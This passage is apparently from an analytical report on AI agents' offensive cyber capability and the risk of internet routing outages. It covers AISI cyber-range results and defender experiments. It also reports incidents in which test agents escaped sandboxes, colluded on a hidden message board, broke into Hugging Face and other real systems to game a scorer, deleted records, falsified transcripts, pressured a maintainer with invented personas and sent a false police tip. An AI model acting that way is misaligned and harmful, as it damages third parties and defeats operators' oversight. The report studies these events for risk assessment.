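Few networks do this, but they include some of the largest. Of the 606 networks whose behaviour Cloudflare could work out, 64 rewrote the label to the version that wins ties. Six of the 16 carriers at the top of the internet's hierarchy did so. Carriers do it for money, because winning more ties attracts more paying traffic. In the IPv4 test, the rewriting carriers gained 12 paths that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, an increase of 18%, and in the IPv6 test they gained 40%. Operators have known about the practice for years. In *HE.net BGP origin attribute rewriting*, a message to a mailing list for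 network engineers, Steenbergen (2012) recalled a network that had been notorious for it "a few years back".

The 70% figure can exaggerate the effect of rewriting on ordinary routes, because Cloudflare deliberately gave most of its test routes unusual labels. About 90% of the routes in public archives already carry the label that the rewriting networks prefer, so rewriting doesn't change them, though some presumably carry it because a network rewrote them earlier. A simulator that followed the standard would still send some traffic to the wrong carriers, even with a perfect map. Since rewriting favours large carriers, the simulator would probably spread traffic too evenly and slightly understate the effect of losing one of them.

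### Things that fail together

The more serious understatement arises because routing maps leave out the buildings, cables and power supplies that separate networks share. Sahoo and Acharya (2026) point out in *Disjoint in Name Only* that a company with a backup connection from a second provider can still lose both connections if a digger cuts a conduit where both providers lease fibre. They looked for this problem among 68 submarine cable systems on twelve routes between continents. Depending on the route, 31% to 100% of cable pairs had landing points in the same coastal zone, with a radius of 25 kilometres. The same rule picked out ten of the eleven pairs known to have been damaged in the same event in 2024, although cables that land close together won't necessarily break together.

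Sahoo and Acharya also tried to detect shared failures from routing data alone, by looking for pairs of networks whose routes disappeared within the same minute during documented physical incidents. None of the twelve pairs they expected to show this pattern did, but it appeared in 44% of comparisons in which they had deliberately shifted the timing. Using the pattern to repair a routing map would therefore add noise.

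Almost everything shares a dependence on electricity. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, describe the blackout of April 2025, which cut power to Portugal for 12 hours and Spain for 16. Data centres stayed up on backup power, but traffic at four major exchange points in the region fell by 33 to 70%, presumably in large part because homes and offices had no power. A model of routes alone would not capture most of that loss. Shreedhar and colleagues also found that European exchange points in general have a concentrated dependence on the grid, and that traffic from a failed site mostly moves to nearby sites, which may be on the same failing grid. A power failure can therefore remove both the main routes and the backup routes that make the network look resilient in a routing model.

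Shared software can also link networks that have no other connection. Frey and colleagues note that separately run networks often rely on the same equipment and programs, and that administrators don't always know what their own systems run on. Most maps show each network as a single point that either works or doesn't. No map of links could have predicted what happened in 2010, when a research announcement disrupted live routers. A model that leaves out shared software therefore misses the rare fault that hits many networks at once. But a model in which every router behaved identically would overstate the damage, because a flaw in one maker's product leaves other makers' routers running.

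Overload belongs on the same list, since congestion on one carrier can push traffic onto the next. Researchers still have trouble including it in their models. *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) leaves traffic flows, rerouting and cascades to future work, ten years after the Lancaster team asked for better models of them.

### Engineers are missing too

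In the Lancaster simulation, a deleted carrier never comes back. In practice, the carrier's engineers would try to restore it, and engineers at other networks would block bad routes and move traffic by hand. Frey and colleagues report that operators dealt with most major hijacks manually within a few hours. A model that omits this human response therefore overstates the disruption from a moderate fault, particularly how long it lasts.

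In a very large outage, the error might go the other way. Frey and colleagues found no formal procedure for recovery across many networks, only improvised cooperation, and engineers cooperate largely over the internet. Vermeer has the same worry about deliberately shutting down the internet, because people would then have to fight the rogue AI without being able to use it to coordinate. If all the big carriers had gone down, the first to return would attract traffic meant for the rest and might collapse again. Operators would therefore have to restore connections gradually and in step with competitors they might have no easy way to reach.

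## What controlled tests of AI on closed networks show

The Lancaster simulations simply remove a carrier from the network. Whether an AI system could cause such a loss depends first on its skill, and the best public evidence on skill comes from closed networks that testers build for AI models to attack. In early 2024, by AISI's account, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. By December 2026, two models were taking control of the research systems of a hardened, simulated company in every completed run. Most of these tests had no active defender, and results were more mixed in the few that did.

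### From hidden flags to simulated companies

The simplest hacking test is a capture-the-flag puzzle. A tester hides a string of text, called the flag, on a computer with a security weakness, and the player has to find the flag. A program can mark the answer, which suits AISI because it often has little time to test a new model before release. But *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists several ways these puzzles differ from real attacks.

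Most puzzles use one operating system, Linux, and at most a handful of machines, all visible to one another, so the player hardly has to explore. Designers leave out exploring a big network because human players find it dull, although Ghanem thought it was one of the areas where the difference between people and models most needed measuring. Puzzles also rarely include realistic monitoring, and Ghanem said avoiding detection was probably the first ability to check. The player doesn't have to affect anything either. An agent could be very good at finding flags but poor at making a connected system do something in the outside world, which is closer to what a routing outage would require.

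Scores on public puzzles can also be too high because people post the solutions online. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* lists retrieving such solutions among its agents' behaviours. There are also fewer puzzles left that models can't solve. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time in April 2026, whereas no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

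AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges. Ghanem said it fills powerful physical servers with virtual machines, which lets the testers mix operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network and install real monitoring software. They can also plant clues in one part of the network that make sense only in another, which is hard to do with software that assembles ranges automatically. Ghanem suspected that good ranges are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

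### The first complete takeovers

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's ranges of this kind, a small company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

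AISI concluded from this that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once somebody had given it access. The model could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology (the computers that control industrial equipment). It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that range, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

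A newer version of the same model soon did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good versions would show a gap that large in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first solution of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so the ability was not limited to one company's model.

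AISI measures the pace of progress separately, with a set of short, self-contained tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by so much that the test could hardly measure them. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

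That is strong evidence of fast-growing skill at isolated tasks. AISI says these results don't show how that skill would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be a harder range and expected it to remain difficult. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The work took five months. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for corporate, management and research systems. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the network "threat-modelled", meaning its designers worked out in advance how an attacker might proceed and tried to prevent it. The agents' only goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no hints about how to do it.

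GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in some headlines was the fastest run, which cost about $50.

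The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so it beats this network reliably. If its true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect record would happen less than one time in 20. But all 12 runs were against the same network, with the same strengths and mistakes, so as evidence about company networks in general, they are closer to one observation than to 12.

The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the systems they faced, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. It suggests that the models were not only replaying attacks they had read about in training, which makes the result more relevant to unfamiliar equipment, including a carrier's.

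Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The most important was a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks they effectively began as an attacker with a foothold would. The result is therefore weak evidence about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which should separate the ability to break in from the ability to operate once inside.

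Nobody was defending the network, but its machines ran automatic protection. One of Windows' own protections was off because it worked badly with the virtual machines. The software also lacked the latest security fixes, as it does at many real companies. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations accumulate. An intruder would have fewer ways into such a network but would also find it easier to navigate.

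The models also ran without their cyber safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter limits on risky requests and offers a more permissive version to security professionals it has approved.

Evaluators also disagree somewhat about what counts as a hardened target. AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened, while Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both can be right, because "hardened" has no fixed standard. The definition matters because OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. AISI says the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models. Nobody has published a result that shows how hardened a large carrier's routers are by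 comparison, and carriers presumably vary.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion and GPT-6 Astra 52%, although Sol lost every run on Zero Energy and Astra won every run it finished. Astra, the newer model, was apparently much better at breaking in but barely better at avoiding detection, at least on Irregular's tasks. Poor evasion matters most to an attacker who has to stay inside a network for a long time, as someone trying to keep an outage going probably would.

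### What AI adds for people with little skill

AISI uses its ranges to test a model working alone. RAND examined how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers, in two studies that reached seemingly opposite conclusions within a month of each other.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test, a randomised trial commissioned by AISI. Its 157 participants ranged from novices to people with some technical background. Half could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, all of them attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of linked tasks.

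The chatbots made little measurable difference. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The gains in speed and most of the estimated gains in completion could have been due to chance.

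"Insignificant" here means that the trial couldn't clearly distinguish the effect from chance, not that the researchers showed it to be zero. If novices made up about half of the sample, each novice group had around 40 people, and a difference would have to reach roughly 20 points to stand out clearly. A trial of that size could easily miss a real 18-point gain. The chatbots helped most on the first questions of each chain, which suggests that they were better at getting beginners started than at helping them finish. Refusals also got in the way, as half of the people with AI had at least one request turned down, and 40% of those had to ask again three times or more.

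In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model operate a computer. They ran it with two models that were current in April 2026. Their instructions contained no real security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process froze. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, while people in the earlier trial had eight hours. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total.

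The second study used newer models and had them act directly instead of advising a person, so comparing it with the first can't show how much each change contributed. The second study also included no novices. Its claim that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks is an inference from how little the researchers had to do. The inference seems reasonable, though a real beginner might give up for reasons a RAND researcher wouldn't notice.

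The two studies bear on who might try to cause a routing outage. The second leaves little reason to think that people without skill are harmless to systems with known, unfixed weaknesses, although the first alone would have suggested that they are harmless for now. Neither study tested whether a beginner with an agent could make any progress against an organisation that was defending itself, so Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders.

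One agent also saved time and money by building on what a different agent had already done to the same target. This complicates simple calculations about large numbers of attempts, because the attempts are not independent if one agent's partial success makes the next agent's work easier. In that case, a long series of failures may be less reassuring than it looks.

### Adding a defender

Most tests that include a defender come from one group, centred on the Spanish security company Alias Robotics. In the earliest, *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between AI teams on a commercial training platform. The two teams in each match received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4.

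The defenders did better than the attackers only when any fix counted as a success. They fixed at least one weakness in 25 of 46 cases (54%), while the attackers gained access in 13 (28%). But a fix has little value if it takes the service down, and the defenders fixed something while keeping the service fully available in only 11 cases (24%). In only seven (15%) did they also keep every intruder out. Neither of these last two rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28%, although with 46 cases a moderate difference could go undetected.

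In 14 of the 25 cases with a successful fix, the computer did not stay fully available, sometimes because the defending agent made an unrelated mistake. A company protecting secret documents may accept a few minutes offline, but being offline is the harm a network operator wants to prevent. An AI defender that acts quickly but makes mistakes could cause part of an outage itself.

The contests are old for this field, and more than half of the matches ended in a draw. The group's later experiments used a stronger model and larger networks. In one military-style scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacking agent took over all 16 machines when unopposed and none when an AI defender was present. On a simulated company network, the defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed.

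A smaller model, which Alias Robotics designed for customers who don't want to send their data to a cloud service, did much worse on that company network. It noticed the intruder ten times faster than the larger model did, but then it locked itself out and failed to replace passwords. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. This run falls well outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 55% for attacker success against defenders. Early detection does little to end an outage if the response fails.

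*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), which the group published in June 2026, is the most informative of these tests. It reports on 20 experiments, ten on a simulated company network and ten on a simulated military one. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known state-linked hacking groups. The defender, either the same model or the smaller one from Alias Robotics, had monitoring software and a 30-minute head start to tighten security.

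The attacker won all ten experiments on the company network, capturing between 2 and 12 machines each time. Every experiment on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Neither the choice of defender nor the group that the attacker was imitating changed the result. Since the attacking model was the same throughout, the networks must largely explain the difference.

It is less clear how much the defenders contributed. In the group's earlier work, an unopposed attacker took about four hours to take over the company network and about 48 to take over the military one. Each experiment in June lasted about six hours, including the defender's head start, so an attacker would probably not have had time to take over the military network even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers on the military network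 had run out of workable ideas and were repeating the same scans well before the end. That may be true of those runs, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone started a new agent each day.

Even with this doubt, the June study is a good reason not to assume that a success rate on one network will hold on another. Carrier networks are not built like the simulated company's, and may not be built like the military network either. A result of ten out of ten on one design and zero out of ten on another gives almost no basis for predicting the success rate on a third.

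The companies behind this work also have a commercial interest in the results. Alias Robotics sells AI security products, including the smaller model in these experiments, and CYBER RANGES, which provided the June networks, sells simulations to governments and armed forces. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, an article on Alias Robotics' website, describes the model's speed in hardening a network as "the Holy Grail" for defence ministries. A company that sells AI defence benefits if AI attackers look frightening and also if AI defenders look effective, so the results could be biased in either direction. To their credit, the researchers published their own model's worst failure. Still, results from an organisation with nothing to sell would be better, and AISI has said that it is working on ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

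None of these experiments used human defenders, so they don't show how well a real operations team would do against an AI attacker, whether or not the team had AI help. Such a team knows what its network normally looks like and can phone colleagues, but its members are not always on duty and sometimes ignore alarms.

### Why the scores may be too low

Controlled tests can underrate the models as well as overrate them, partly because testers cap the computing power an agent can use. They usually set the cap in tokens (short pieces of text, often a few letters long). They also tend to give the agent fairly simple software to work with. An attacker with money and patience wouldn't have to accept any of these limits.

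AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular, which found that models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models had mostly got stuck early, so a larger budget helped them little.

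Success rose by about the same amount each time AISI doubled the budget. This sounds like a natural brake, since each further gain costs twice as much as the last. But the sums involved are small. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which works out at between five and six points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens. At the price of AISI's most expensive runs, just under $60 for up to 50 million tokens, that would still cost less than $3,000 an attempt. (Nobody knows whether the pattern does continue that far. At some point an agent that has misunderstood the problem just goes on misunderstanding it.)

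The same caution applies to failures on Zero Energy. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and says better software around the model, or a person steering it, could improve on the Astra results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The test results give a minimum estimate of an agent's skill only under the conditions of the test. A bigger budget wouldn't show how the agent would cope with defenders, because the tests had none, and in a defended network a longer run also gives defenders more time to notice it. So the tests probably underestimate how well a patient attacker could solve a hard technical problem, but overestimate how easily the same attacker could complete an attack while people are trying to stop it. These errors don't cancel out, because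 they affect different steps on the way to an outage.

### How much of this is about routing

None of the results above measures routing disruption. The testers counted flags, completed steps or captured machines, and no published score shows how many destinations became unreachable or for how long. Some of RAND's challenges were in "network operations", but the researchers measured whether participants completed an attack. The availability score in the 2025 contests comes closest to measuring disruption, but it covered single computers.

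These experiments also provide no results for benign routing work, such as setting up a router correctly or finding the cause of a fault. This leaves a gap in the evidence on accidents, where the AI system would already have an operator's permission and wouldn't need to hack anything. Testers could study this by giving an agent routine maintenance jobs on a simulated group of networks and counting how many destinations were still reachable afterwards. A model with a perfect record on Zero Energy might do well or badly, because breaking into a network and maintaining one require different habits. An attacker can try something, fail and try again, but an engineer who works that way on a live router may cut off customers with the first attempt.

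One reason to apply these results to deliberate attacks on routing is that the Astra models used study and experiment to cope with systems whose weaknesses nobody had planted. That ability isn't obviously limited to office computers. Carriers also have offices, staff accounts and ordinary company software, so skill at attacking company networks is somewhat relevant to gaining access to a carrier. However, control of a carrier's office systems doesn't necessarily bring control of its routers. The effect of a routing change also depends on other networks' private policies, which an intruder in one network can't look up. The Zero Energy agents could test their ideas on the systems they wanted to control, but an agent trying to predict how a routing fault would spread couldn't practise on the internet in a comparable way without other operators seeing the results.

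## What AI agents have done on live systems

The hacking skill that AISI and others measured on closed networks matters for routing only if an agent can access a live system. In 2026, agents accessed quite a few. Some went beyond the limits of a test, criminals or governments used others, and some had the operator's permission.

Accidents during testing are the best documented incidents, because AI companies keep records of what their models do in tests and can review them later. Criminals don't publish such records, so testing accidents probably make up a smaller share of all incidents than of publicly known ones.

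### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known case began as an internal OpenAI test of hacking skill. On 8 July 2026, the company started running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to break a piece of software and retrieve a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had also reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do.

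About 1,200 of the agents found a way to talk to each other on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the board held more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

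The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. In an earlier notice, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had used four accounts on four other services. From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster.

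The harm was mostly stolen secrets and extensive cleanup. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The company apologised for "any disruption" but did not describe an outage. Someone with full control of a server can usually switch it off, so the agents could presumably have done more damage. They had no reason to, because their goal was to get information from the servers.

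The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. On Thursday 16 July, the company announced that it had detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week, but it did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service. The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the first message board, but the people leading the response didn't know the board existed. When testing resumed, the agents set up another.

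OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring.

### What the agents were after

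Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for another way to get a passing score; they did not set out to do damage. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI first reported in July that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already got the right flag by cheating and expected the scorer to also check that they had obtained it legitimately. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so attacking Hugging Face for several days did not improve the agents' scores.

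So an AI system can have a reason its operator would never think of for attacking a network. That makes motive a poor guide to whether an agent might disrupt something. But an agent won't necessarily come to want an outage by accident, because one that is searching for information needs its target to stay online.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones together that one agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, even if it had run for a very long time. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others put their own tasks at risk by running experiments so that the rest could learn from the results, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. As in RAND's test of Claude Code, one agent's work could make the next agent's easier.

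But the agents also duplicated work, ignored one another's requests to pause and blocked one another's jobs. By the morning of 12 July many of them had reached the end of their runs, including every central coordinator that the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly for that reason and partly because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer. The agents had no equivalent of a botnet's owner, who would have started more of them, and the company whose computing power they ran on was about to shut them down.

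### Dangerous swarm or poor containment?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called it a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. Amodei drew on it when he warned about swarms of agents. People who read the case this way are worried because agents that nobody had connected organised themselves, divided up the work and carried on after recognising that it was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active as the attack gathered pace and found that over 90% quickly joined in.

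Vishal Misra, a computer scientist, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher, attribute the incident to lax containment or negligence instead. OpenAI's own account contains plenty of evidence for this view. The company gave agents with reduced safeguards some tasks they may have had no legitimate way to solve, left its monitors off and failed to pass on a warning from May. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that running the model with the software and instructions used in the public ChatGPT could reduce how often it tried to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

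That is strong evidence that the test conditions mattered. It is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, because a hundredth of a large number can still be several agents, and one agent was enough to start the message board that the others joined.

"Negligence" also fits some parts of the story better than others. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about, so the escape itself is hard to call careless. Failing to watch the agents, or to act on what staff saw in May, looks much more like negligence. And containment can't explain why agents in the same conditions made different choices. A few read the message board and left. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't take part.

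Both readings are relevant to access, which Vermeer considered the main obstacle to disrupting routing. If poor containment was to blame, the agents got in through a series of oversights that carriers also tend to make. If the agents' behaviour was to blame, agents will look for such oversights without being told to. A carrier would want to isolate its routers either way. On the second reading, training a model to stop when a task turns out to be impossible might also have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it would not protect a carrier against somebody who has trained or modified a model to keep going.

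The two explanations also make different predictions. If OpenAI was simply careless, other organisations' tests should have gone better.

### Claude and four break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic added a fourth case in September.

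All four happened during capture-the-flag tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude had no barrier to get past. Each of these agents also worked alone, for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials, reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available, and the model then got into a security company's systems. In a third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it identified the company as real. In the fourth, in January,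 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since Claude had been given false information about its environment. Six weeks later, Anthropic partly took this back after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When there were clearer signs that it was on the real internet, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

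The research model's decision to stop was also unreliable. When the researchers reran that part of the test, the model kept attacking in most runs.

Newer models show signs of improvement. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The models may have correctly suspected that nothing was real, so these figures may not predict what they would do outside the simulation.

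This is useful evidence in the dispute over Hugging Face. Anthropic could have blamed only a faulty connection, but it investigated further and found fault with its models too. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented every one of these incidents. Both explanations therefore seem to apply, with an operator's mistake creating an opening that a reckless model then uses.

A carrier would have particular reason to worry about an agent that mistakes a live system for an exercise, because the sensible way to test an AI system for managing routers is on a practice copy of the network. If someone left that copy connected to the real routers, the agent might run experiments that affect real customers while believing that everything was simulated.

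### A test with the internet left on

AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, and it involved no escape. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' safeguards to see what a capable attacker could do with them. It ran a cyber range challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

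Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on somebody being alert.

As at OpenAI, agents went outside the test partly because the task looked impossible. A mistake in the instructions led some to believe that they could succeed only by doing so. Others went outside it even though they had everything they needed.

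One of the agents also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Cooperation between agents that should have been separate is therefore not unique to OpenAI's systems, though it was on a much smaller scale at AISI than on the message board. News reports suggest that OpenAI has also had more than one such case. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news article, mentions other OpenAI agents that cooperated to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, while looking for information.

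### Forms, fees and a false tip

Anthropic judged the behaviour in the cases it disclosed in October to be much less serious than the earlier break-ins, and the real-world impact to be minimal. Most people would not call all of the cases hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits on one of its own tools. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

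The sensitive form was one the Philadelphia police use to collect tips about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). It left the name and contact fields empty. The tip arrived on 18 July and doesn't seem to have taken up police time (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

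Sending the tip took no skill, since anybody can fill in the form. Even an agent that isn't good at hacking can do something its operator would never have allowed, so network operators can't conclude from a low hacking score alone that an agent is safe to deploy. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for all its internal evaluations.

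### How long it took anyone to notice

The delays varied from days to months.

| Incident | Agents acted | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 5 days at most |
| Hugging Face break-in | From 11 July | OpenAI, 19 July | 8 days |
| AISI's test | From 25 July | AISI, 28 July | 3 days |
| False murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic, by 7 October | Over 2 months |
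| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | Anthropic, 24 July | About 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | January | Anthropic, August | About 7 months |

The incidents discovered quickly were all caught by security systems that were monitoring for unusual activity at the time. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records, and it started searching only because of OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything.

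Searches of agent records can miss incidents, and the records themselves can be unreliable. Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. It also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation. In the OpenAI case, agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, though only on a small scale.

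Once people noticed what the agents were doing, they stopped them fairly quickly. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity that triggered a most severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

These delays are better evidence of how long an agent could keep its access than of how long an outage would last. Copying a database has no obvious effects, so an intruder can go unnoticed for months, and an agent might keep access to a carrier's network for just as long. Customers would notice a large outage because they would lose service, so causing one would reveal the agent's presence.

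Finding the cause could still take time. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says it then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. A carrier that relied on a commercial model for the same work might also lose access to the model during an outage, because it reaches the model over the internet.

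### Agents working for criminals and states

An agent can also cause harm by doing what an attacker asks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, the program that RAND later tested, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same program in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and had got into a small number of them. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings, and it reported login details that didn't work.

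Both cases are more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks by late November 2026, which suggests that many more people are now using AI this way. OpenAI expects other models, including freely downloadable ones, to soon match what its own did at Hugging Face.

Neither attacker was trying to cause an outage, which fits Lohn's view that people skilled enough to cause serious disruption usually want something else. The lack of a large outage in these two campaigns is therefore weak evidence that AI-equipped attackers couldn't cause one.

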